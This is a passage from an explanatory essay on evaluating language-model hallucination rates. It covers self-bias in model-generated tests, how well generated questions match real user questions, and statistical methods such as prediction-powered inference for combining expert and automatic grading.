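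In Silencer, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, several models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions and reconsider their reference answers using the other models' replies. The method then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result. In mathematics, the changes to individual questions reduced self-bias from 0.12 to 0.10, combining the tests reduced it to 0.02, and the weighting reduced it to 0.01. Much of the drop occurs simply because each model is now tested on only a few questions of its own.

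Silencer reduced self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation with results on human-written tests from 0.66 to 0.83, averaged over three kinds of task and two ways of generating questions. It uses about 30% more tokens than the basic method.

The reference answers improved much less. The share of mathematics answers that o3-mini graded as correct rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one in nine was still wrong. On such a test, a model with a true error rate of 4% would appear wrong about 14% of the time. Silencer can make comparisons between models fairer, but a hospital couldn't use the resulting percentage as a hallucination rate.

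### How much of this applies to hallucination tests

Self-bias is probably smaller in most short-answer hallucination tests than in these experiments. Xu and colleagues' graders judged translation quality without a reference answer, so preference could affect their scores much more than it could when a grader only has to decide whether "28.0" matches "24.8".

The generators in Yuan and colleagues' experiments also had to work out the reference answers themselves, whereas PreciseWikiQA's generator reads them in a Wikipedia section. It has to answer from memory when tested, so it is less likely to make the same mistake twice. Llama 3.1 70B wrote PreciseWikiQA's questions and reference answers, graded the replies, and was one of the 13 models tested. Even if it had repeated all its faulty reference answers, it would have gained at most about 2.8 points over a model that repeated none. It was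 wrong in 37% of its attempts, compared with 27% for Llama 3.1 405B and 45% for GPT-4o, so a gain of that size couldn't have moved it past either model. It could also have graded its own replies leniently, which would have added to its advantage, but the paper doesn't measure that.

The most direct evidence from a hallucination test comes from the invented names in HalluLens, where models did not consistently do better on names they had generated themselves. When Mistral Nemo was the only generator, it accepted its own names less often than the other models' names, though still 75% of the time. But names from Llama 3.1 405B were harder than the others' for both Llama itself and GPT-4o. Combining three generators seems to even out these differences. When Bang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the three, the ranking of the models they compared stayed the same.

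Xu and colleagues found the most self-bias in low-resource languages, where generated tests are especially tempting because few experts can write, for example, a medical test in Bemba. Tests that a program builds from a database, such as AntiLeakBench and PhantomWiki, avoid this bias because no model writes them, but they can still contain errors from the database.

### Which safeguard helps with which problem

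| Safeguard | Wrong reference answers | Grader mistakes | Author's advantage | Grader's favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several generators | Little help | No help | Reduces it | No help |
| Independent grader | No help | Helps only if more accurate | No help | Removes preference for its own replies |
| Human checks | Correct those they find | Measure and correct them | Reduce it by correcting reference answers | Can reveal it |

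A model used as a grader may score answers from closely related models too generously, as well as its own, so it should come from a company whose models aren't being compared. This is hard to arrange for a ranking that includes every major developer. Using several graders from different companies could reduce the bias, but they may make some of the same mistakes.

Human checks are most efficient when experts look first at the most suspicious items. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which examined tests for automatic fact-checkers, four models flagged doubtful labels and five of the authors reviewed them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a similar process for 4,917 items, in which models select items for review but only experts can change a label. Neither process is likely to catch a mistake that all the models share, such as a common misconception.

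The hospital's experts could start by checking the replies that the grader marked wrong. With 1,475 questions and the error rates above, the grader would mark about 155 replies wrong, but only about 56 of them would be real errors. At ten minutes each, checking these replies would take about 26 hours, compared with about 246 hours for the whole test. Correcting only these would make the measured error rate too low, because it would miss the wrong answers that the grader accepted. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the accepted replies, so that the hospital can estimate how many errors the grader missed and adjust the rate.

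## Whether generated tests predict behaviour in real use

Even with correct reference answers and an impartial grader, a generated test can give a misleading hallucination rate if its questions differ from those people ask in real use. Researchers check this by running the same systems on generated questions and on questions from people. They usually compare how the two sets rank the systems, which is less demanding than comparing the rates. If a test gives half of every system's true error rate, it still ranks the systems correctly, but a hospital that relied on the rate would expect half as many errors as it gets.

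### Four collections of documents

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It tests systems that search a collection of documents before answering, like the legal tools described earlier. Two of the four collections, SQuAD and ASQA, use Wikipedia. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, hold documents from the software company Pega, and their questions come from real users of the company's chatbots.

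Each collection had between 94 and 100 human-written questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each collection from 20 randomly chosen documents, or from 50 for Launchpad, where the documents were short.

In one experiment the language model stayed the same and the search settings changed. The system passed on one passage, five, ten, or ten with no minimum relevance. In the other, the search stayed the same and the language model changed between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model (missing from Sales, because Pega had withdrawn it). Van Elburg and colleagues then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

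$$\tau=\frac{A-D}{A+D},$$

where $A$ is the number of pairs of systems that both sets of questions put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Four systems form six pairs, so one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

The table shows the average tau over the four collections when only the search settings changed.

| Score used to rank the systems | Average tau |
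|---|---|
| BLEU (wording shared with the reference answer, focused on precision) | 0.84 |
| ROUGE (shared wording, focused on recall) | 0.67 |
| Similarity of meaning to the reference answer | 0.67 |
| Context precision (whether the search puts useful passages first) | 0.08 |

The generated questions ranked the search settings much as the human ones did, except on context precision. But when the language models changed, several correlations were low, some were negative, and no score or collection gave consistently good agreement.

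The first result is limited evidence because more passages usually meant better answers on both sets, so almost any set of answerable questions would produce that order. Van Elburg and colleagues also had so few systems to compare that they ran no significance tests. Two unrelated rankings of four systems have a 1 in 6 chance of a tau of at least 0.67.

The breakdown is uncertain for the same reason. With about 100 questions, a 20% error rate has a margin of error of 8 points, so if the five language models were close, even their ranking on the human questions may be wrong. Comparing two halves of the human questions would show how much disagreement to expect from chance. In the two company collections, the human reference answers are also edited versions of the chatbot's replies, which could favor models that write like it.

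Faithfulness is the study's closest score to a hallucination rate, since it measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer. It ranked the search settings consistently but not the language models. It also penalised abstention, because a system that declined to answer got zero, the same as one that made everything up.

### Later comparisons

Newer work casts doubt on the reassuring half of the result. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) studied a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The study used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected another 322 from 89 students through a survey. The table shows how often each of three search setups put the right page in the top five results, using the 165 student questions that had a right page.

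| Search setup | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, in ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, in Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, in Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The three setups are effectively tied on the students' real questions, since the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions out of 165. The data therefore don't support Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking inverts, with the best setup on generated questions no longer the best on real ones. Adding keywords did gain almost 5 points on the generated questions, but it gained nothing on the students' and made the search slower. The fall of about 30 points or more from generated to student questions is far too large to be chance. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would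 have scored 54.5% on the student questions, the same as the best of the three setups.

Other results are closer to van Elburg and colleagues'. *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding a suitable AI agent for a task, ranks search methods in broadly the same order on generated and realistic requests, though scores are notably lower on the realistic ones. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) found similar results for generated and original queries across search methods, with one exception. Both papers compare methods that differ a lot, so a rough test is enough to distinguish them.

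The evidence for using generated tests to compare language models is more favorable than van Elburg and colleagues' experiment suggests, at least for averages over many subjects. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) ranked 13 models on generated and human questions from 12 datasets. The rank correlation between the two sets of questions was 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 when models wrote their own answers, as in most hallucination tests. The correlation also depended heavily on which model generated the questions. For multiple choice, it ranged from 0.25 with a small Llama model to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick.

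These figures probably make generated tests look better than they are, because a language model first rewrote most of the human questions so they would make sense without their source text. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question naming Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. The rewriting makes a fair test possible, but it removes some of the vagueness that distinguishes human questions from generated ones. Llama 4 Maverick did the rewriting and then did best of the generators on multiple choice, though Majurski and Matuszek report that using other rewriters made little difference.

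A hospital cares about one subject, and generated tests agree less with the original tests on single subjects than on averages across subjects. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects and ran eight models on both versions. It reports a perfect rank correlation for average scores, though this is based on seven points even though there were eight models. The correlation was only 0.30 when each model's score in each subject was treated separately.

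### Why people's questions are different

Generated questions are usually more specific than those people write. In the Warsaw study they averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and were sometimes as short as "Timetable?". Survey respondents may write less than they would to a chatbot, so the real gap could be smaller. But van Elburg and colleagues saw a similar contrast in ASQA, where a person asked how many state parks Virginia has and GPT-4o asked which award Ethan Peck won at a 2009 film festival. Extra detail can act as a hint, and Majurski and Matuszek found that generators that wrote very long questions tended to produce easier tests.

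A generator can use terms from the answer even when it hasn't seen a document. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of situations that people had earlier used to write search queries. In one, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for its symptoms in humans, but a model added "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the searcher would probably learn only from the results. With a plain prompt, 33.5% of the models' queries contained at least one term flagged as coming from the answer. Telling the models to avoid such terms reduced this to 20.7%.

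The flagging was imprecise, since human reviewers judged that only 45.5% of a sample of flagged terms required research. The flagged terms also explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores. They are a sign that models write differently from searchers, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the change in results to broader differences in vocabulary and to gaps in the relevance labels.

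The topics differ as well. Class schedules made up 27% of the Warsaw students' questions but 8% of the generated ones, while the share about internships was more than four times as high in the generated set. Generating more questions doesn't correct this, because the generator spreads them over more documents instead of concentrating them on the few that people ask about.

For a hallucination rate, the most serious difference is that a question written from a document has an answer in that document. Of the students' questions, 49% had no matching page, because they needed personal details or live information or were too vague. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong on 4% of questions that its documents answer and invents an answer to 30% of those they don't. A generated test reports 4%. If 49% of the staff's questions were of the second kind, the real rate would be

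$$0.51\times4\%+0.49\times30\%\approx17\%.$$

The 49% comes from one faculty's survey, and a hospital's share could be much lower. Even if the share were 10%, the rate would be 6.6%. RIKER includes questions with missing answers, but its designer chooses how many, so the test can't measure how often such questions come up in practice.

Most generated questions also come from a single passage, which probably explains the near-zero agreement on context precision. The top search result was usually enough to answer the generated questions, but on most of the human sets, a system that saw only one passage did clearly worse. A nurse who asks whether two drugs are safe together for a patient with kidney disease may need information from three documents, and a model can combine that information incorrectly even if it interprets each document correctly.

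Every system van Elburg and colleagues tested did worse on the human questions than on the generated ones, so an unfiltered generated test is more likely to make a system look too good than too bad.

### Keeping only the hard questions

Many test designers remove easy questions by trying each one on existing models and keeping only those the models get wrong. This makes strong models easier to tell apart, but the resulting hallucination rate describes only the questions the designers kept.

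Suppose a hospital's staff ask 1,000 questions. Models A and B each get 100 wrong, including 40 that both miss. Model C, a newer version of A, gets only 50 wrong, 45 of which A also missed. The test's designer keeps the 100 questions that A got wrong.

| Model | Wrong on all 1,000 | Wrong on the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| A (used as the filter) | 10% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 40% |
| C | 5% | 45% |

None of the rates on the filtered test is close to the real rate. The test makes A look far worse than B, although they are equally reliable, and makes C look slightly worse than B, although C makes half as many mistakes.

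Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same effects in practice. They filtered four tests of language understanding with each of 18 models. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest one. With the scores so close together, the ranking changed from one filter to the next. Almost every model fell in the ranking when it was the filter, usually by several places, and none rose. These models are small by present standards, and the tasks didn't involve recalling facts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size or the type of task.

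TruthfulQA also filtered its questions, discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and then added more without this filter. Haimes and colleagues found that GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered part. AA-Omniscience filters its questions using models from many companies, which spreads the disadvantage among them. But models released later were not used in the filtering, which may explain a little of the rapid rise in its scores.

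Filtering also raises the share of bad questions, because a model that answers correctly still fails an item whose reference answer is wrong. If faulty reference answers cause 40% of a model's apparent errors, as in the earlier example, then 40% of the items in a test made up only of the questions it missed would have faulty reference answers. Phang and colleagues likewise found that stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

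The same concern applies to hard questions written by models. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write tests in medicine, mathematics and other fields. The models that wrote more invalid questions also tended to write questions that separated strong from weak models less well (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suggest that many tests look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. However, the correlation is based on only six data points, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, the best test writer.

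### How designers choose their questions

The estimate that a hospital needs 1,475 questions assumed that they would be a random sample of what its staff ask, and few tests come close to that. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model tests from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

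| Practice | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Gave some evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose questions at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or gave a margin of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the 17.1% is an overestimate, because it includes random draws from any defined pool, such as a set of scientific papers. PreciseWikiQA would count because it draws pages at random from Wikipedia, but the questions people ask chatbots are not a random sample of Wikipedia topics.

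The review covers all kinds of tests, not just those for hallucination, and it leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. Categorising the papers also required judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52. The percentages are therefore rough, but the low figures for random sampling and statistics are unlikely to be far off.

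### What isn't in the documents

Better sampling can't help with knowledge that nobody wrote down. An experienced nurse may know that one ward's pumps need a different setting from the one in the manual, or that staff stopped following a guideline months before anyone revised it. A generator working from the manual produces the wrong reference answer, and a model that repeats the manual gets credit. Expert reviewers, such as those who checked HalluHard's questions, might catch this error, but they would be less likely to notice that a question is missing when no document mentions its subject.

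Generated tests can also miss disagreement among experts. If six of ten specialists would give a drug and four would not, a test with one reference answer marks four specialists as wrong. A test could instead record the split and count a model as wrong only if it presents either view as settled. But a generator can't extract the split from a guideline that states only the majority view, so someone has to ask the specialists.

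The profession also has to decide which errors are harmful. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions test designers gave for what they were measuring were contested, and they name "harmlessness" as an example. Suppose model A is wrong in 4% of its answers, 0.1% dangerously, and model B is wrong in 2%, 0.5% dangerously. If a dangerous error counts $w$ times as much as a minor one, the harm per 100 answers is

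$$H_A=3.9+0.1w,\qquad H_B=1.5+0.5w.$$

B is better if $w$ is below 6, and A is better if $w$ is above 6. A language model can suggest a value for $w$, or sort errors into minor and dangerous once it has a definition. But the people responsible for the consequences have to choose $w$, and a pharmacist and a tax lawyer would choose different values. They would also disagree about abstention, which may mean an hour of research for a lawyer but can delay treatment in an emergency.

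### When a rough test is better than none

Companies that deploy these systems often have no better test than a generated one. In a blog post for Pega's *AI Lab* (2026), one of van Elburg's co-authors argues that real questions with checked answers will always be scarce and that adding generated ones is "definitely a good idea". Generated tests are also cheap. One of Majurski and Matuszek's cost about $16 to write and run with their most expensive model.

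I think the argument is strongest when a company is adjusting one system and expects large differences, such as between giving the model one passage and giving it ten. It also holds for catching breakdowns, such as a document update that makes the search return nothing. In both cases the company compares a system with a variant of itself on the same questions, so much of the test's bias cancels out. The Warsaw results show the limit of this approach, since a 5-point gain on generated questions brought the students no benefit.

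A company can also learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model gets 20% of simple, answerable questions wrong, and a check confirms that the reference answers to those questions were right, the model will probably do no better on vague questions that need several documents. A low error rate is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, because the test leaves out many situations where models invent things.

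The argument fails when the test replaces a safeguard. A hospital with no test might have a pharmacist check every answer about doses. If the hospital drops that check because a generated test shows a 4% hallucination rate, but the real rate is closer to 17%, its patients would have been safer without the test.

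## Combining a few expert judgements with many automatic ones

A hospital can have a language model grade 10,000 answers in an afternoon, but the grader's mistakes carry over into the hallucination rate. Its doctors can judge 200 answers more reliably, but a rate from so few answers is imprecise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use both. The hospital compares the doctors' verdicts with the grader's on the same 200 answers to estimate the grader's average error, then corrects the grader's rate by that amount.

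### The correction

Let $e$ be the expert's verdict on an answer and $g$ the grader's, each 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The grader judges a large set of $N$ answers, and both judge a separate small set of $n$. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-g_j),$$

where $\tilde g_i$ is the grader's verdict on an answer in the large set. This is the grader's rate on the large set plus the average gap between expert and grader on the small one.

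Suppose the grader finds hallucinations in 9% of 10,000 answers. On the other 200 answers, the experts find them in 12% and the grader in 8%. The grader's rate is 4 points too low there, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 is 9 + 4, or 13%.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It requires no assumption about how the grader works. A poor grader makes the corrected rate less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

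How precise it is depends on how often expert and grader disagree. For a yes-or-no grader, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance that works out as

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{N}+\frac{d-\delta^2}{n},$$

where $r$ is the grader's rate, $d$ the share of answers on which the two disagree, and $\delta$ the gap between their rates. In the example, the experts mark 24 of the 200 answers as hallucinations and the grader marks 16. If 14 of these are the same answers, the two disagree on 12, or 6%. The corrected rate of 13% then has a margin of error of 3.4 points, compared with 4.5 points for the experts' 12% alone. The grader's raw 9% has a margin of only 0.6 points, but that margin ignores the grader's mistakes.

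The correction can also widen the margin of error. If the grader had picked its 16 answers at random, only about two would have matched the experts' choices. The grader and the experts would then have disagreed on 36 answers, and the margin would have been 5.9 points, wider than if the hospital had ignored the grader.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the grader a weight $\lambda$, which they estimate from the data:

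$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar e+\lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{large}}-\bar g_{\text{small}}).$$

The bars denote averages. A weight of 0 leaves the experts' rate as it is, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight in the example is about 0.8, so the estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 1, or 12.8%, with a margin of 3.3 points. For the random grader, the best weight is almost 0, so the hospital's estimate is 12% again, with a margin of 4.5 points.

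### What an expert verdict is worth

The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the expert's verdicts and the grader's. With the best weight and unlimited automatic verdicts, $n$ expert verdicts are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

verdicts without a grader. A correlation of 0.8 makes 200 expert verdicts worth about 556, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth about 267. With 10,000 automatic verdicts instead of an unlimited number, the 556 falls only to 537. Grading a million answers would therefore hardly help, because only the expert verdicts show how often the grader is wrong.

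An automatic grader can be highly accurate and still correlate poorly with the experts, especially when hallucinations are rare. If a model hallucinates in 4% of its answers, a grader that flags 4% of them at random agrees with the experts 92% of the time and gets the overall rate right. But its correlation with the experts is zero, so it adds no information to their judgements.

The table shows how many fewer expert verdicts the hospital would need with better automatic graders. Without an automatic grader, it needs 1,475 to measure a 4% hallucination rate to within one percentage point. The figures apply to graders that are equally accurate on hallucinations and correct answers.

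| Grader's accuracy | Correlation | 200 expert verdicts are worth | Expert verdicts needed instead of 1,475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.46 | 255 | 1,160 |
| 95.6% (as in HalluLens) | 0.66 | 352 | 840 |
| 97.5% (as with Nemotron) | 0.77 | 484 | 610 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 945 | 310 |

At ten minutes per answer, the HalluLens grader would cut the experts' work from 246 hours to about 140. The experts would still have to give 840 verdicts, far more than is feasible for most expert-written tests.

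### Measured savings

Savings in published experiments have mostly been at the lower end of that range. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried the method on image classifiers, models that predict the effects of protein mutations, and chatbots. For the chatbots, they took 16,000 comparisons in which a person had chosen between two models' replies. They kept only a few of the human choices and had GPT-4o mini choose between the replies in every comparison.

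*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews a similar experiment in which a language model predicted people's answers to a diet survey.

| Task | Gain in effective number of human labels | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Boyeau and colleagues) | about 50% | 33% |
| Protein mutations (Boyeau and colleagues) | about 50% | 33% |
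| Chatbot replies (Boyeau and colleagues) | 20–25% | 17–20% |
| Diet survey (reviewed by Hou and Wang) | about 14% | 12% |

With other graders, the gain on chatbot replies ranged from 20% to 35%. Without the weight, the correction did worse than human labels alone in both the protein experiment and the diet survey.

A much larger saving comes from *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), which tests systems that search documents before answering. A language model writes questions, correct answers and wrong answers from the documents. Small graders learn from these to check, among other things, whether the passages support an answer. People then label a few hundred examples for the correction. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 labels and concluded that at least 150 were necessary. Van Elburg and colleagues note that this minimum applies to each subject area.

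In the main comparison, ARES ranked nine systems more accurately than human labels alone while using 78% fewer labels. ARES used 300 labels in total, while the alternative used 150 for each system, or 1,350. The saving came from using one set of labels for all nine systems, so someone testing a single system would have needed 300 labels with ARES instead of 150. The nine systems were also artificial. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made them by mixing right and wrong examples in known proportions, so each contained the same kinds of mistake, whereas real systems differ more.

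ARES has also measured hallucination directly, on two collections of answers that people had already checked against their sources. In one, based on Wikipedia conversations, it estimated that 47.8% of answers were faithful, when the true share was 45.8%. In the other, based on news articles, it estimated 83.5%, when the true share was 85.9%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues present this as a success because both estimates were within 2.5 points of the true share and each used only 200 human labels.

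Estimates from the 200 labels alone would probably have been about as close. Their standard errors would have been 3.5 points on the conversations and 2.5 on the news articles, both larger than ARES's actual errors. The graders were also weak. On the conversations the grader was right 62.5% of the time, which suggests a correlation of about 0.25 and a gain of 7%. On the news articles it was right 84% of the time, less often than a grader that called every answer faithful, which would have been right 85.9% of the time.

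### When the grader is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that such modest gains are unavoidable in an important case. Let $b$ be the share of the tested model's answers that are correct, and $A$ the share on which grader and expert agree. They assume that

$$0.5\le A\le b.$$

It follows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the grader can at most double the effective number of expert verdicts, however many answers it judges. The paper also proves that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data, as long as it treats the questions as interchangeable.

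A grader that marks every answer as correct agrees with the experts exactly $b$ of the time, so the assumption means that the automatic grader is right no more often than this. It can still be informative. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions, and the grader flags all 40 wrong answers along with 40 correct ones. It agrees with the experts on 960 answers, or 96%, which is also the model's score. But half of its warnings are false, so combining it with 200 expert verdicts is only as informative as having 384 expert verdicts. No grader that satisfies the assumption could do better on this model.

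Dorner and colleagues chose this assumption to describe tests of the newest models, where the grader is often an older model that has to work out the answer itself. On yes-or-no questions, $A$ is then the grader's own accuracy. Such a grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets only the questions the grader gets right, and a second model gets those and some others right. On yes-or-no questions, the grader marks the second model's additional correct answers as wrong, so the better model gets the lower score.

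In experiments on MMLU, leading models of the time graded each other and weaker models. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when they graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the gain sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain somewhat, but not above a factor of two for the strongest models.

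The limit doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as in the many hallucination tests that give the grader a short reference answer. If the grader is 97.5% accurate and the tested model is wrong on 20% of questions, 200 expert verdicts are worth about 1,385. If the model is wrong on only 4%, they are worth 484 with the same grader. If the grader makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the tested model, with $\epsilon$ at most 1, the gain is at most $2/\epsilon$. The gain therefore shrinks as the tested models improve, unless the graders improve as fast.

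Questions in legal research and medical advice rarely have a short reference answer, so the limit is more likely to apply to them. Expert verdicts also cost the most in these fields.

In a later revision, Dorner and colleagues say their claim that no method can do better applies only when experts judge answers picked independently at random. A hospital might gain more by choosing which answers its experts judge, for example by sampling more heavily where the grader is unreliable. When Dorner and colleagues sampled separately from different groups of questions, adding a grader rarely gained more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

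### Comparing models

A hospital comparing several models may want to use one set of expert verdicts for all of them, as ARES did. This is risky because the automatic grader may catch one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Suppose models A and B each hallucinate in 10% of their answers, and the grader catches 80% of A's hallucinations but only 50% of B's, with no false alarms. It then reports 8% for A and 5% for B. If experts check only A's answers, the hospital will find that the grader's figure is 2 points too low. Adding 2 points to both figures gives 10% for A and 7% for B, even though both models hallucinate at the same rate.

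Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem with a different correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. The Rogan-Gladen estimator works from two properties of the grader, the share $s$ of hallucinations it catches and the share $f$ of correct answers it wrongly flags:

$$\hat\theta_{RG}=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the hospital's first example, the grader caught 14 of 24 hallucinations (58%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 176 correct answers (1.1%), so this method gives 13.7% instead of 13%. The method is attractive because $s$ and $f$ could be the same for every model, and the hospital would then need to measure them only once. But when the grader is poor, $s-f$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error.

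Fiedler tested whether $s-f$ is the same for different models by having Mistral Large grade the answers of two, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics it was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that chance could explain. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's. When the values differ this much, correcting both models' scores with expert labels from only one could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better. PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs expert verdicts on each model's answers. If five models need 200 verdicts each, the hospital has to pay for 1,000, plus another 200 whenever a new model comes out.

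Other methods also use the grader's two error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to adjust a pass mark. If the hospital requires a model to hallucinate in less than 5% of its answers, the grader in the example would have to flag less than about 4% of them, with a further allowance for uncertainty in the error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimate itself and can let them vary between groups of answers.

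The correction can matter most when the grader agrees well with people, yet researchers often skip it because of that agreement. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated numerical scores and found that testing for differences in the raw grades gave the most false positives when agreement was "almost perfect" by many common measures. This is probably because a consistent grader has little random noise to hide a small systematic bias.

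Arawjo recommends using a grader only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. The grader in the first example, at 0.47, would pass. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but a hallucination test needs many more. If 4% of answers contain hallucinations, a sample of 15 has a better than even chance of containing none.

Even 200 expert judgements can be too few when the automatic grader is very good. If the grader agreed with the experts on all 200 answers, the usual formula would treat the correction as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. But a grader that is wrong on 1.5% of answers has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200, and an error of 1.5 percentage points matters when the hallucination rate is 4%.

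If the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the scores may need rescaling first. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that, on two public collections of model answers, rescaling the scores to match about 100 human labels recovered most of the precision lost to a badly scaled grader. Rescaling also improved the ranking of models on one of the collections.

### Which answers the experts judge

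The correction treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so it passes on their mistakes. For *Med-HEAL* (2026), which studies hallucinations in medical models, three medical students judged answers about patient records. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.29, mainly because a first-year student was stricter than the other two. If that student had supplied the hospital's 200 verdicts, the corrected rate would have been too high. Experts should also check the facts themselves instead of comparing each answer with the test's reference answer, so that the correction covers faulty reference answers as well as the grader's mistakes.

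The experts also have to judge a random sample of answers, not only those the grader flagged, even though most hallucinations are among the flagged ones. In the first example, 14 of the 16 flagged answers were real hallucinations, so on flagged answers the experts' rate is 87.5% and the grader's is 100%. Adding that gap of −12.5 points to the grader's 9% gives an impossible hallucination rate of −3.5%. If the experts also check a random sample of the unflagged answers, as suggested earlier, the hospital still has to weight each group by its true size.

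Hou and Wang make the same point about surveys. Random sampling justifies applying the gap from the small set to the large one, and without it the analyst has to make assumptions about how the sample was chosen. Boyeau and colleagues offer a version that reweights the labelled examples when the two sets differ, but reweighting can't add kinds of question that the experts never saw.

The correction also doesn't fix a biased choice of questions. If all 10,000 questions come from a generator, and the 200 are a random sample of them, the 13% is a sound estimate of how often the model hallucinates on generated questions, which tend to be easier than the ones people ask. The problem remains if the experts judge 200 answers to real questions while the large set still consists of generated ones. Suppose the experts find hallucinations in 20% of the answers to real questions and the grader flags 14%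 of the same answers, while the grader's rate on the generated questions is still 9%. The formula gives 9 + 6, or 15%, but the experts' 20% is the better estimate for real questions.

To estimate the hallucination rate in real use, the hospital has to draw both sets of questions from what its staff ask. If they already use a chatbot, its logs may hold thousands of questions, and the experts need to judge the answers to only a few hundred. But logged questions come without reference answers, so the automatic grader has to assess each answer without one. For a good model, the hospital therefore probably can't reduce the number of expert verdicts it needs by more than half.
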